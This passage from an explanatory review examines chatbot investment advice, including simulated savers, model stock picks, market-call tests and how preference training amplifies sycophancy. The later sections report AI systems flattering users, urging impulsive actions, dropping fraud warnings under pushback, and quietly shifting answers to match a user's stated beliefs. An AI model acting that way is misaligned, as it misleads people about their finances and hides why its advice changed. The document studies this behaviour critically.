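The searches also made GPT-5.4's explanations sound better informed. Ross and Lo had two models from other companies compare its explanations with and without web search, and they always rated the version with search as better grounded in market conditions. Current interest rates help a client choose a savings account, but recent market performance is a much weaker reason to change a long-term portfolio, and it will have changed by the next time the client asks.

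### Money already invested

Each simulated person asked for advice every year, so the lifetime simulations offer some evidence about what happens when clients come back. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the yearly change in each person's percentage in shares with the change that market movements alone would have caused. Full rebalancing would give a slope near 0, and leaving the portfolio alone would give a slope of 1. The slope for GPT-5.2 was 1.01. If a rising market lifted someone's shares from 60% to 65% of the portfolio, the percentage stayed at about 65% after the next round of advice. Earlier research on real households found a slope of about 0.5.

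This is encouraging for concerns about needless action. Over as many as 68 rounds of differently worded questions, the model rarely advised people to change what they already owned. But it seems to have left old holdings alone mainly because it was discussing where to put new savings. The slope stayed at 1.00 with a detailed prompt that stated the client's balances and asked for professional advice based on portfolio theory.

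The corresponding missed action is rebalancing. Suppose a client puts $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, adds nothing, and earns 7% a year on the shares and 3% on the bonds. After 20 years, shares make up 76% of the portfolio. New savings can offset some of this drift if they go into bonds, and the simulated people held a smaller percentage in shares as they aged. As with the French savers, neglecting to rebalance may reduce returns only slightly, and the main harm is that the client loses control over how much risk she takes.

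GPT-5.2 also advised people to draw little from their savings. When simulated workers lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the model's advice cut their spending by a similar proportion, even though they had money set aside that could serve as an emergency fund. In retirement, more than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb. The detailed prompt improved the advice on both points, so some of the problem was how little information the survey respondents had given the model.

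The user's mood may also lead to unnecessary changes. When a message mentioned economic conditions, usually worries about inflation or recession, chatbots recommended putting about 2 percentage points less in shares than they did for otherwise similar people. Choukhmane and colleagues consider this a reasonable precaution, and it may be for someone whose job is at risk. But if the worry comes only from the news, the user is selling or avoiding shares because of a headline. The effect is small, about $2,000 on a $100,000 portfolio.

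The weight models give to stated risk tolerance could have a larger effect. Ross and Lo point out that investors tend to overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. A model that relies on what clients say would recommend more shares after prices have risen and fewer after they have fallen, even if the client's finances and plans haven't changed. Irrelevant material can also change how much risk a model takes. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng found that images with a positive tone raised the share of risky choices a model made by 16.8 percentage points but barely affected the probabilities it stated.

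The simulated people asked for advice only once a year, and always as if for the first time. Someone who asks a chatbot every evening whether to sell gives it far more chances to recommend a needless trade. Measuring how often it does so would require an audit that repeats the question for a client whose circumstances have not changed.

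## Stock picks, market calls and complex products

A chatbot that recommends index funds to someone who asks how to save may answer quite differently when someone asks how to beat the market. Starting in August 2025, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan asked models how to beat the market and recorded the answers daily (*AI Managed Household Portfolios*, 2026). They also asked models to manage an existing portfolio. The models put the money into a few large technology companies and recommended trades far more often than ordinary households trade. However, these were answers to requests for active investing. On a platform where researchers could see what real investors typed, the models mostly suggested funds unless the investor had named a share.

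### Asked to beat the market

Carlin and colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT (5.0 and 5.2), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. One prompt asked for a portfolio of shares that would beat a market index over a year, and another asked for active management. An index fund cannot beat its own index, so the first prompt largely rules out the plain advice chatbots give to savers, which is to buy an index fund. The researchers collected each answer before anyone knew how the shares would perform. This avoids a common flaw in tests on past prices, where a model may have learned from its training data which shares went up.

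ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 holdings and put 18–20% of the money into the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *AI managed household portfolios*. Gemini's portfolios held a median of 4.5 stocks. Across the models, semiconductor companies averaged 40.9% of the portfolio. ThinkAdvisor, a trade publication for financial advisers, reports that ChatGPT's portfolio became more concentrated as the model managed it, and that the other models' portfolios seemed to do the same.

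Twenty holdings usually remove most of the risk from individual companies, but shares in one industry tend to move together. If the correlation in the earlier diversification example were 0.6 instead of 0.3, 20 equal holdings would have a volatility of about 24%, not 17%.

The models also chose shares that tend to move more than the market. The usual measure of this is beta, the percentage a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The average beta was 1.6, so if the market fell by 20%, the portfolio would typically fall by about 32%. In January 2026 the researchers added a prompt with a target beta of 0.9 to 1.1, and the models stayed near the top of that range.

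Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention largely explains the choices. The recommended companies appeared in an average of 156,800 news articles, against 16,500 for the average company in the database. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the recommended companies were also about 15 times as large as the average company. An index fund that weights companies by market value would also hold many heavily covered companies. The researchers' regressions provide stronger evidence that attention was a major driver of the recommendations.

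The most important result for restraint is the turnover of the actively managed portfolios, which averaged from 3.13% a day for ChatGPT 5.0 to 9.05% for Claude. Over 252 trading days, this adds up to about 790% and 2,280% a year, or roughly ten and thirty times the 75% that Barber and Odean found for the average household. These figures may count sales as well as purchases, but even if halved to correct for that, they are extremely high. Spreads on large American shares are narrow, but even at 0.05% for each purchase and matching sale, turnover of 790% costs 0.4% of the account a year and 2,280% costs 1.1%, and tax would add to that.

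A client who asks for active management invites some trading. But the client's finances rarely change overnight, and an adviser can manage a portfolio actively and still conclude on most days that nothing needs to change.

The picks beat the S&P 500 by 1.75% over six months, but much of this could be a reward for risk. If the market returns 3% more than cash over six months, a portfolio with a beta of 1.6 should beat the market by about 1.8 percentage points without any skill. Carlin and colleagues compared each share with a group of companies of similar size, recent performance and ratio of accounting value to market value. The advantage shrank to 0.64%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They found no abnormal return after allowing for trading costs or for the industries the models preferred. A client who followed the models would have taken extra risk and traded constantly,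 with no clear evidence that the choice of shares improved returns.

### The same few companies

Older models favoured large technology companies too. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They combined details such as the user's budget, time horizon and risk tolerance into 16,200 prompts and gave each prompt to every model five times, producing 567,000 samples. The prompts covered shares, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and portfolios that mixed asset classes.

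Most of these prompts named the type of product the user wanted. The instructions also limited the model's output to product names and, in some cases, amounts. A model following them could not tell a user that an index fund would suit them better than a list of shares.

Microsoft was among the three shares that received the most money from each of the seven models, and Apple was in the top two for six of them. Qwen-Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, put 31.57% of the money it allocated to shares into Apple. GPT-4o named an average of 3.54 companies per answer. Microsoft made up 23.34% of those names, so it appeared in about 83% of the answers.

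To summarise this concentration, Zhi and colleagues used the Gini index, a measure of inequality. They ranked the *n* products a model had recommended from least to most frequent. If *x*ᵢ is the number of times the model recommended product *i*, the index is

Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ ÷ (*n* × Σ*x*ᵢ)

The result is 0 if every product appears equally often and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all appearances. It averaged 0.95 for shares when calculated from amounts of money.

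A high Gini index does not necessarily mean bad advice. If a model recommends one cheap global fund 1,000 times and 99 other funds once each, it scores 0.90, although nearly all its clients get a sensible holding. A model that recommends only three overpriced funds, equally often, scores 0. The index is more informative for shares, where heavy concentration in Apple or Microsoft adds risk that a fund would remove.

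Simple instructions did little to change the pattern. Zhi and colleagues tried four, including one to reason step by step and one to treat every group fairly. The index for amounts fell by an average of only 0.02. The fairness instruction reduced it by 0.17 for Gemini 1.5 Flash but slightly increased it for DeepSeek-V3.

Zhi and colleagues suspect that well-known companies dominate the recommendations because they dominate the training data. If so, a model's recommendations could change whenever news coverage changes. The older models tended to recommend Apple and Microsoft, while ChatGPT 5.0 tended to recommend Nvidia. An investor who asked for the best shares each year and replaced the old picks with the new ones might pay trading costs to follow changes in publicity. However, the two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

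### Picks that users did not request

To learn what models suggest unprompted, researchers need questions that don't already ask for shares. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) uses such data from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform whose assistant runs on ChatGPT and Gemini. The records link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the trades that followed. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and reports no financial interest in it.

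*Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of prompts, while the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of answers. When the investor had not mentioned a share or ticker, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for exchange-traded or mutual funds. One Vanguard fund that tracks the whole American share market received 54% of the recommendations. This concentration would count as a strong bias on the Gini index, but the fund is a good purchase for someone who owns five technology shares.

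Investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended buying something, though some may have already planned the purchase. To separate the assistant's effect from such plans, Baldinger compared how purchases changed around the different dates when people started using it. The share of new purchases that went into index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points, an increase of about 23%. Baldinger estimates that investors lost 0.43 percentage points less expected return a year to poor diversification, or $430 less on a $100,000 portfolio. The least diversified investors lost 1.01 points less.

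These results are encouraging, and they come from real rather than simulated trades. But they mainly concern what people bought, and a recommendation to buy a good fund is still a recommendation to trade. Buying with new savings costs almost nothing, but if the investor sells shares at a large profit to pay for the purchase, the tax could cancel several years of the benefit.

How often the assistant proposed a purchase also depended on how the platform instructed it. In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each question) to encourage recommendations of specific tickers. It reversed the change in January 2026. According to Gupta, the proportion of answers that explicitly recommended buying a ticker rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases going into funds rose by 8 percentage points while the instruction was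 in force and fell by 8 points afterwards. Some of the additional recommendations may have been useful, since they moved people towards funds, but investors' need to buy is unlikely to have risen and fallen as sharply as the recommendations did.

### Monthly market calls

A market call is a forecast that a price or market will rise or fall, offered as a reason to trade. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested whether chatbots make good market calls. Both work at the CNMV, the Spanish markets regulator, which published the working paper without endorsing its views. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 companies in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index. They asked for scores from 0 to 1 based on each share's expected return over the coming month.

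They asked in three ways. The first was a simple question of the kind a casual investor might type, with no guidance on method. The second gave a scoring formula in which valuation and growth each counted for 20%, and financial health, price trends, industry outlook and sentiment each counted for 15%. In the third, people reviewed the answers to the second prompt and got the model to correct its mistakes.

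For each model and method, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk then built a portfolio that bought the five shares with the highest scores and sold short the five with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The researchers also checked how often the models correctly predicted whether a share would do better or worse than the index.

| Method | Correct predictions | Average monthly return above the index |
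|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 55.4% | 0.35% |
| Prescribed formula | 57.9% | 2.24% |
| Formula with human review | 57.1% | 3.04% |

The simple question produced a return statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its 55.4% accuracy means getting about 19 of the 35 shares right each month, when tossing a coin would get 17 or 18. Even a coin may be too easy a standard, because if a few large companies push an index up, most shares lag behind it, and predicting that every share will lag would be right more than half the time.

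The reviewed answers did much better, but there are several reasons for caution. An advantage of 3.04% a month compounds to about 43% a year, which hardly any professional manager sustains. With only ten monthly results, a *t*-statistic (the average result divided by its estimated error) must exceed about 2.26 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Gemini (about 3.1) and Perplexity (about 3.0) passed that threshold, but ChatGPT (2.0) and DeepSeek (1.7) did not. Reviews sometimes continued after the month began, so early price movements could have influenced the reviewers even though the rules excluded later information. The method also needs a person who can spot errors in financial ratios, which many users cannot do.

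The reported returns also leave out trading costs. The strategy could replace all ten positions every month, and it requires short selling, which many households cannot or should not do. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) recommends testing such strategies over at least one full market cycle, including rising and falling markets, and deducting realistic costs. A ten-month test that doesn't deduct costs is weak support for trading on a chatbot's forecasts.

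The models' explanations were often more convincing than the work behind them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk list 22 types of error in four groups: finding data, interpreting it, calculating, and checking or explaining the result. One model assessed Amadeus, the Spanish travel-technology company, using the accounts of an unrelated company called Amadeus Fire. Others treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign when the formula counted it as a good one, or gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct figure was 0.56. One model gave every bank the same default score of 0.85. The paper does not give error rates, but it reports that newer versions made fewer mistakes.

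Some of these faults could cause trades on their own. Models sometimes gave a company a different score when the researchers asked again with an equivalent prompt. Suppose an investor holds the five highest-scoring shares, and the fifth and sixth score 0.75 and 0.74. If those two swap places the next time the investor asks, the investor sells one and buys the other, although nothing about either company has changed.

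Official company filings improved forecasts when the question was simple. When Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk averaged the original scores with scores based on the filings, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 57.9% and the monthly return rose from 0.35% to 1.02%. Better information may improve a forecast, but the improvement still has to cover the cost of trading on it.

Because the study required models to give a forecast for every share, it does not show how often they would volunteer one. GPT-5.2 offered none to the simulated saver who asked about falling interest rates.

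### How confident a forecast should be

These scores were meant to reflect expected returns, not probabilities, although a score of 0.85 looks like an 85% chance of success. An investor deciding whether a trade is worth its cost needs to know how likely the forecast is to be right.

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match what happens. Of all the events given a 70% chance, for example, about 70% should occur. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how good a set of probabilities is:

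Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability that an event will happen, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose two forecasters each predict that 100 shares will beat the index, and 55 of them do. The first says 90% every time. Each correct call adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

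(55 × 0.01 + 45 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.370

The second makes the same predictions but says 55% every time:

(55 × 0.2025 + 45 × 0.3025) ÷ 100 = 0.2475

Both forecasters chose the same shares, but the first scores much worse because of overconfidence. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the first forecaster's score and only slightly worse than the second's.

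We can see where the difference comes from by rewriting the score. If a forecaster always states *p* and is right a proportion *q* of the time, the average score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term depends only on how often the forecaster is right. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. For the overconfident forecaster, it is (0.90 − 0.55)² = 0.1225, which is the difference between 0.370 and 0.2475.

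Overconfidence can make a needless trade look worthwhile. Suppose that switching from an index fund into a share gains 2% relative to the fund if the forecast is right and loses 2% if it is wrong. Switching and later switching back costs 0.4%. At a 90% chance of success, the expected gain before costs is 1.6%, so the trade appears to pay. At 55%, the expected gain is 0.2%, so the investor should expect to end up behind the fund after costs. The trade breaks even at 60%, which is higher than the average accuracy of any of the three methods in the Spanish test.

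Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk did not collect probabilities, so their results cannot show whether the models were calibrated. Good calibration alone wouldn't make the forecasts valuable. A chatbot that reported a 55% chance of being right would still be of little use for picking stocks, but its users would have better reason not to trade.

### Options, leveraged funds and cryptocurrency

A complex product is an investment whose payoff or cost is hard for a retail client to judge. Buyers of some complex products can lose money even when their market call is correct. Suppose a share costs $100, and an investor pays $5 for an option to buy it at $100 in three months. If the share is at $103 when the option expires, the option is worth $3 and the investor has lost $2. If the share is at or below $100, the investor loses the full $5.

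A leveraged fund multiplies the daily return of an index, often by two or three. Suppose an index falls 10% one day and rises 11.1% the next, returning to where it started. A fund that doubles each day's return falls 20% and then rises 22.2%, so $100 becomes $80 and then about $97.80. The investor loses 2.2% even though the index is unchanged. Repeated swings can cause much larger losses, which would surprise a buyer who expected simply to double the index's return.

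The available results suggest that models usually recommend small amounts of cryptocurrency. When Zhi and colleagues asked for portfolios that mixed asset classes, all seven models gave cryptocurrency the smallest share. Speculative holdings were also small in the lifetime simulations.

The models were less selective when the prompt asked for cryptocurrencies by name. Across all the prompts, each model recommended between 69 (Qwen-Plus) and 305 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) different coins. A list of 305 almost certainly includes obscure coins that are hard to value or sell. But the user in these prompts had already decided to buy cryptocurrency, and the output rules did not allow a warning.

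The evidence on options and leveraged funds is much thinner. None of these studies tested whether a model suggests either to someone who hasn't asked. Zhi and colleagues left both out of their product categories, and Carlin and colleagues asked for shares. The short positions in the Spanish study came from the researchers' trading rule, not from the models' advice. Baldinger's data come closest, but the 90% figure for funds does not separate leveraged funds from ordinary ones. More than half of the recommendations were for a plain index fund, so leveraged funds made up less than half, if any were recommended.

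## How user approval can reward agreeable advice

Developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their replies. If people prefer replies that agree with them or sound exciting, training can make a model more agreeable or exciting without improving its advice. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It could encourage needless trading, because an investor who asks about a share has often half decided to buy it. There is good evidence that training on approval can make models more agreeable, but the claim that agreeable models cause more trading is mostly inference.

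### From ratings to replies

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, then learns from examples of good answers. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with raters reading two replies to the same message and choosing the one they prefer.

The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two replies, the reward model assumes that

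P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If two replies have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either, and the wider the gap, the more likely they are to choose the higher-scoring one. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

The developer then tunes the chatbot to write replies with higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from how it wrote before, since the reward model is most reliable for replies like those the raters saw. The tuning tries to maximise

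average reward − *c* × drift

where drift measures how much the probabilities of different replies have changed, and *c* is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an investor asks whether to change her portfolio after an eventful week in the market. One reply is lively and suggests a trade, and the other says that nothing needs to change. If 60% of raters prefer the lively reply, the gap between the two scores is

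ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.405

The best solution to the tuning problem has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to analyse how agreement grows. The new odds of the lively reply are the old odds multiplied by exp(score gap ÷ *c*). If the model began by giving each reply half the time, the old odds were 1. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the new odds are

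exp(0.405 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 2.25

so the model gives the lively reply 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or 69%, of the time. With a weight of 0.2, the odds are about 7.6 and the share is 88%.

A weight of 1 would reproduce the raters' 60 to 40 split, and any lower weight would exaggerate it, so a modest preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. In the last case, 40% of raters preferred the quieter reply, but users would see it only 12% of the time.

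Developers can get a similar result without tuning by having the model draft several replies and sending the one with the highest score. If half the drafts are lively and the lively ones always score higher, the highest-scoring of four drafts will be lively 94% of the time.

The effect also depends on how often the model gave the lively reply before tuning. If it did so only 1% of the time, a weight of 0.2 would raise that to about 7%. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, tuning changes little when the model already gives the same kind of answer almost every time.

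Shapira and colleagues focus on replies that agree with a user's false belief. Such replies become more common if they tend to score higher than corrections. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and this gap predicted whether the tuned model would become more sycophantic. Raters seem to be one source of this gap. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing comparisons and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

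Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. This works best when the user is wrong. But an investor who wants to sell may be right, for instance because she has a credit card balance to pay off, and a penalty on all agreement would discourage useful trades as well as needless ones. To avoid this, the developer would first have to know which trades were worth their cost.

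Raters judge a reply within minutes, while the cost of frequent trading builds up over years. They can easily notice that a reply is dull or discouraging, but they can't see how following it would affect the account 20 years later.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which user approval appears to have rewarded agreeable advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

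OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback, which sometimes favours more agreeable replies, probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

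A small group of users then tried the update and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

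This is a company's early assessment of its own product. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it's unclear how much the thumbs ratings alone contributed. None of OpenAI's examples involves investments, but a model that encourages impulsive actions would be a poor adviser for someone tempted to trade.

The case does show how many people a change in training can reach. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back models that behave badly, even if users like them.

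### The adviser people preferred

User ratings would be a safer guide if people could tell good investment advice from bad. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They recruited 64 people at a university who were interested in investing and got usable data from 60.

Each participant played an investor described in a short written profile, such as a cautious one who wanted steady dividends. The participant first chatted with an AI adviser that tried to learn the investor's preferences. The two then discussed four companies, one at a time, and the participant ranked the companies by how much they would want to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each company on how many of the investor's three main preferences it met. Every participant tried two versions of the adviser and rated both.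 All the versions ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

Takayanagi and colleagues judged the advice by how closely a participant's ranking matched the expert's. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With four companies and no ties, it equals

1 − (sum of the squared differences in rank) ÷ 10

Swapping two neighbouring companies in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers it to 0.8.

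One group of 29 participants compared an adviser that used the investor's preferences with one that ignored them. Using the preferences raised the average correlation from 0.11 to 0.31. The correlation was 0.48 when the adviser had captured more than half of the preferences, but −0.23 when it hadn't, meaning that participants then tended to favour the wrong companies.

Participants barely noticed the difference, rating each adviser's knowledge of the stocks 5.69 out of 7 on average. Only one of the seven questions about the adviser, on whether it provided the financial knowledge they needed, produced a statistically significant difference.

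The other 31 participants compared two personalities. The researchers instructed one adviser to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and more anxious. The extroverted adviser produced worse rankings, with an average correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.26 for the conscientious one. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89; p = 0.005). Their overall satisfaction with it was also slightly higher, but that difference could easily be chance. They reported significantly more emotional trust in it only in cases where both advisers had understood the investor's preferences.

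The advisers' language helps explain the preference. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. Takayanagi and colleagues read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser stressed the good points of an investment and passed over serious drawbacks.

The evidence that people liked the extroverted adviser more is stronger than the evidence that its advice was worse. The gap in correlation is 0.14, smaller than the drop from swapping two adjacent items in a perfect ranking, and the researchers don't report a significance test for it. The researchers also instructed the extroverted adviser to be low in conscientiousness, which may have made it careless. The participants were playing a role with no money at stake, and the model was much weaker than current ones.

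Even so, the result is a reason not to measure the quality of advice by user satisfaction. Training on ratings like these would reward the cheerful adviser even though its advice was no better and possibly worse. The study is weaker evidence about needless trading, because participants had to rank four companies as possible purchases and neither adviser could recommend leaving the money where it was.

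### Investors who were sold on a fraud

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that models did not give weaker warnings to investors who were keen to buy, contrary to the study's preregistered prediction. A model that always sought approval would have dropped its warnings to these investors.

The experiment used seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 3,360 conversations about 12 investments. Three were ordinary funds, three were risky but legitimate, and six had clear signs of fraud. One of those six had supposedly earned 40% a year with almost no volatility. The investor opened half the conversations by asking for an honest assessment and was already enthusiastic in the rest. The investor then pushed back twice, for example by claiming to have done the research or to be committed to the purchase. GPT-4o scored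 the strength of each warning from 0 (no warning) to 5 (an unambiguous warning of fraud).

For the fraudulent schemes, first replies to enthusiastic investors scored an average of 4.64, slightly higher than the 4.57 for replies to neutral investors. Across all the scenarios, models that had declined to endorse an investment later reversed themselves in only 9 of 3,350 replies.

Some models weakened their warnings under pressure. GPT-4o mini's average score fell by 2.33 points after the first pushback. In one conversation about a fund that resembled Bernard Madoff's, it dropped its warning and gave the investor a checklist for going ahead. GPT-4o's score fell by about half a point, while Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger. Because the models differed so much, these results don't support a general claim that training on human preferences makes a model give in to investors.

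Powdthavee also asked 1,201 American adults to act as the adviser in the same scenarios. Before the investor applied any pressure, 13–14% of them endorsed the fraudulent investments, while none of the models did. The participants were members of the public, so we can't tell from this how professional advisers would have done.

Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override the tendency to agree when the signs of fraud are clear. Another possible reason, based on the formula for preference training, is that a model that almost always warns against a fraud before tuning has few agreeable replies for the tuning to reinforce. Neither explanation applies as well to an ordinary needless trade. Swapping one large company's shares for another's is legal and may even turn out well, so the model has no obvious danger to warn about.

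The results for risky but legitimate investments, such as a property fund that borrowed heavily, are closer to that situation. Gemini's warnings scored an average of 1.93 in these scenarios, against 3.60 for Claude's. Gemini's low scores reflect poor judgment of risk more than a tendency to agree with users, because its warnings were already weak in its first replies.

Powdthavee also told four of the models to maximise user satisfaction. Their fraud warnings became 0.44 points weaker, but every reply still contained one. A provider can therefore make a model's warnings milder by changing its instructions, without retraining it.

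### Agreement over a whole conversation

A model may behave differently in a conversation, where an investor can push back on its answers, than in reply to a single question. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a large difference in an experiment on charitable giving. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to donate if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The analysis covered 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

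When Maier and colleagues put the choice directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, compared with about £36 from human advisers. The researchers think the model ended up close to the human figure by accommodating users' views.

The model affirmed what the user planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, so people also pander to those they advise, though less often. Participants found the model more trustworthy and more convincing. Agreement may not be the only reason, because the model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers wrote 65. But participants who found their adviser more sycophantic, whether a person or a model, also tended to find it less manipulative.

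People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences were not statistically significant.

How much to give away is a matter of personal values, so a model that adapts to the user may be doing nothing wrong. The finding is more troubling for investment advice, where some trades are poor choices however the client feels about them. A model that first recommends an index fund might give in after ten messages from someone who wants to buy a single company's shares. Maier and colleagues did not test this, but their results are a reason not to assume that a model will stick to its first answer.

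An agreeable adviser could also affect decisions without changing the average, by making generous people give more and reluctant people give less. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes an experiment that could detect this. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, most of them for real money. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after a chat with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

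The chatbots were sycophantic, as 62% of the points they raised supported the user's initial view. But the chats brought people with opposite views closer together. Without a chat, the decisions of the two groups differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The chats reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

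One decision was how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund for a year. In one chat, a participant was leaning towards savings and said a 15% fall would bother them. The chatbot agreed that keeping more in savings made sense, but it also gave a reason to consider the fund and suggested putting 20% there. The participant did so.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from such replies and allow for the flattery. Consistent with this, the chats closed more of the gap among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. The result for investing is less certain because there were only five financial tasks, which also included a forecast of the American share market. The gap narrowed by 0.15 standard deviations in these tasks, compared with 0.13 in the others, but the financial estimate falls just short of statistical significance at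 the 5% level.

When the researchers instructed the chatbot to help people feel confident in their initial view, the share of its points supporting that view rose to 77%. The chats no longer moved people's views closer together, but they didn't move them further apart either.

Users rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports the opposite preference in a study of advice about personal relationships. The two findings could both be right if people like agreement only up to a point, or if they want reassurance about a quarrel more than about a savings decision. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models. All of them raised more points for the user's view than against it, but models released since 2024 showed no trend towards greater sycophancy.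 This is evidence against the idea that competition for users' approval is making models steadily more agreeable.

Advice that moves clients toward similar decisions doesn't necessarily reduce trading. Suppose one client is inclined to replace half of her portfolio and another to leave his alone. If a chat moves both toward the middle, she trades less and he trades more. Whether the advice helped depends on which of them had a good reason to trade.

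### From agreement to trading

None of these studies tested whether raters prefer a reply that recommends a trade to one that recommends doing nothing, so the 60% in the earlier illustration is an assumption. Raters may well find the trade more interesting, but some might prefer to hear that they can leave their money alone.

Sycophancy can also discourage trading. A client who is nervous about shares may want to hear that keeping $20,000 in an account that pays no interest is sensible. If the model agrees, the client may leave the money there when it should be moved. Whether sycophancy leads to more or less trading depends on what clients already want, and people who often ask about particular shares are probably keener to trade than most.

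An agreeable model doesn't always encourage trading. GPT-5.2, one of the two models used in Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot, is also the model that left old holdings alone in the lifetime simulations. However, the simulated savers were not pressing for a particular trade.

Winder and colleagues suggest that chatbots favour individual shares and recent winners because the text they learned from is full of stock tips and market news, so approval may not be the cause when models recommend active investing. Separating the effects of training text and approval would require comparing the same model's answers to the same questions about whether to trade, before and after preference training.

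Information about a client may sway a model more than the client's arguments do. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions about company accounts. GPT-5.2 answered 87% correctly, and its accuracy did not change when a user rejected its answer and proposed a wrong one. When the researchers instead added a description of the user's beliefs and preferences that conflicted with the correct answer, accuracy fell to 49%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 71% when the user argued and to 24% with the added description.

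The models' answers rarely mentioned the influence. Only 26% of GPT-5.2's did, so a user would usually have had no sign that the answer had changed to suit them. When another model removed the biased details beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 67%, still well below where it started.

Zhao and colleagues wrote the descriptions to contradict the right answers, and a client's real preferences would seldom do so as neatly. The questions also had a single correct answer, unlike most decisions about whether to trade. But chatbot advisers increasingly have this kind of information. A service with access to a client's accounts and past conversations may have evidence that she likes technology shares and has bought them after every fall. That history is useful for judging how much risk she already has, but a sycophantic model could recommend another purchase because of it.

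## Advisers paid to steer the client

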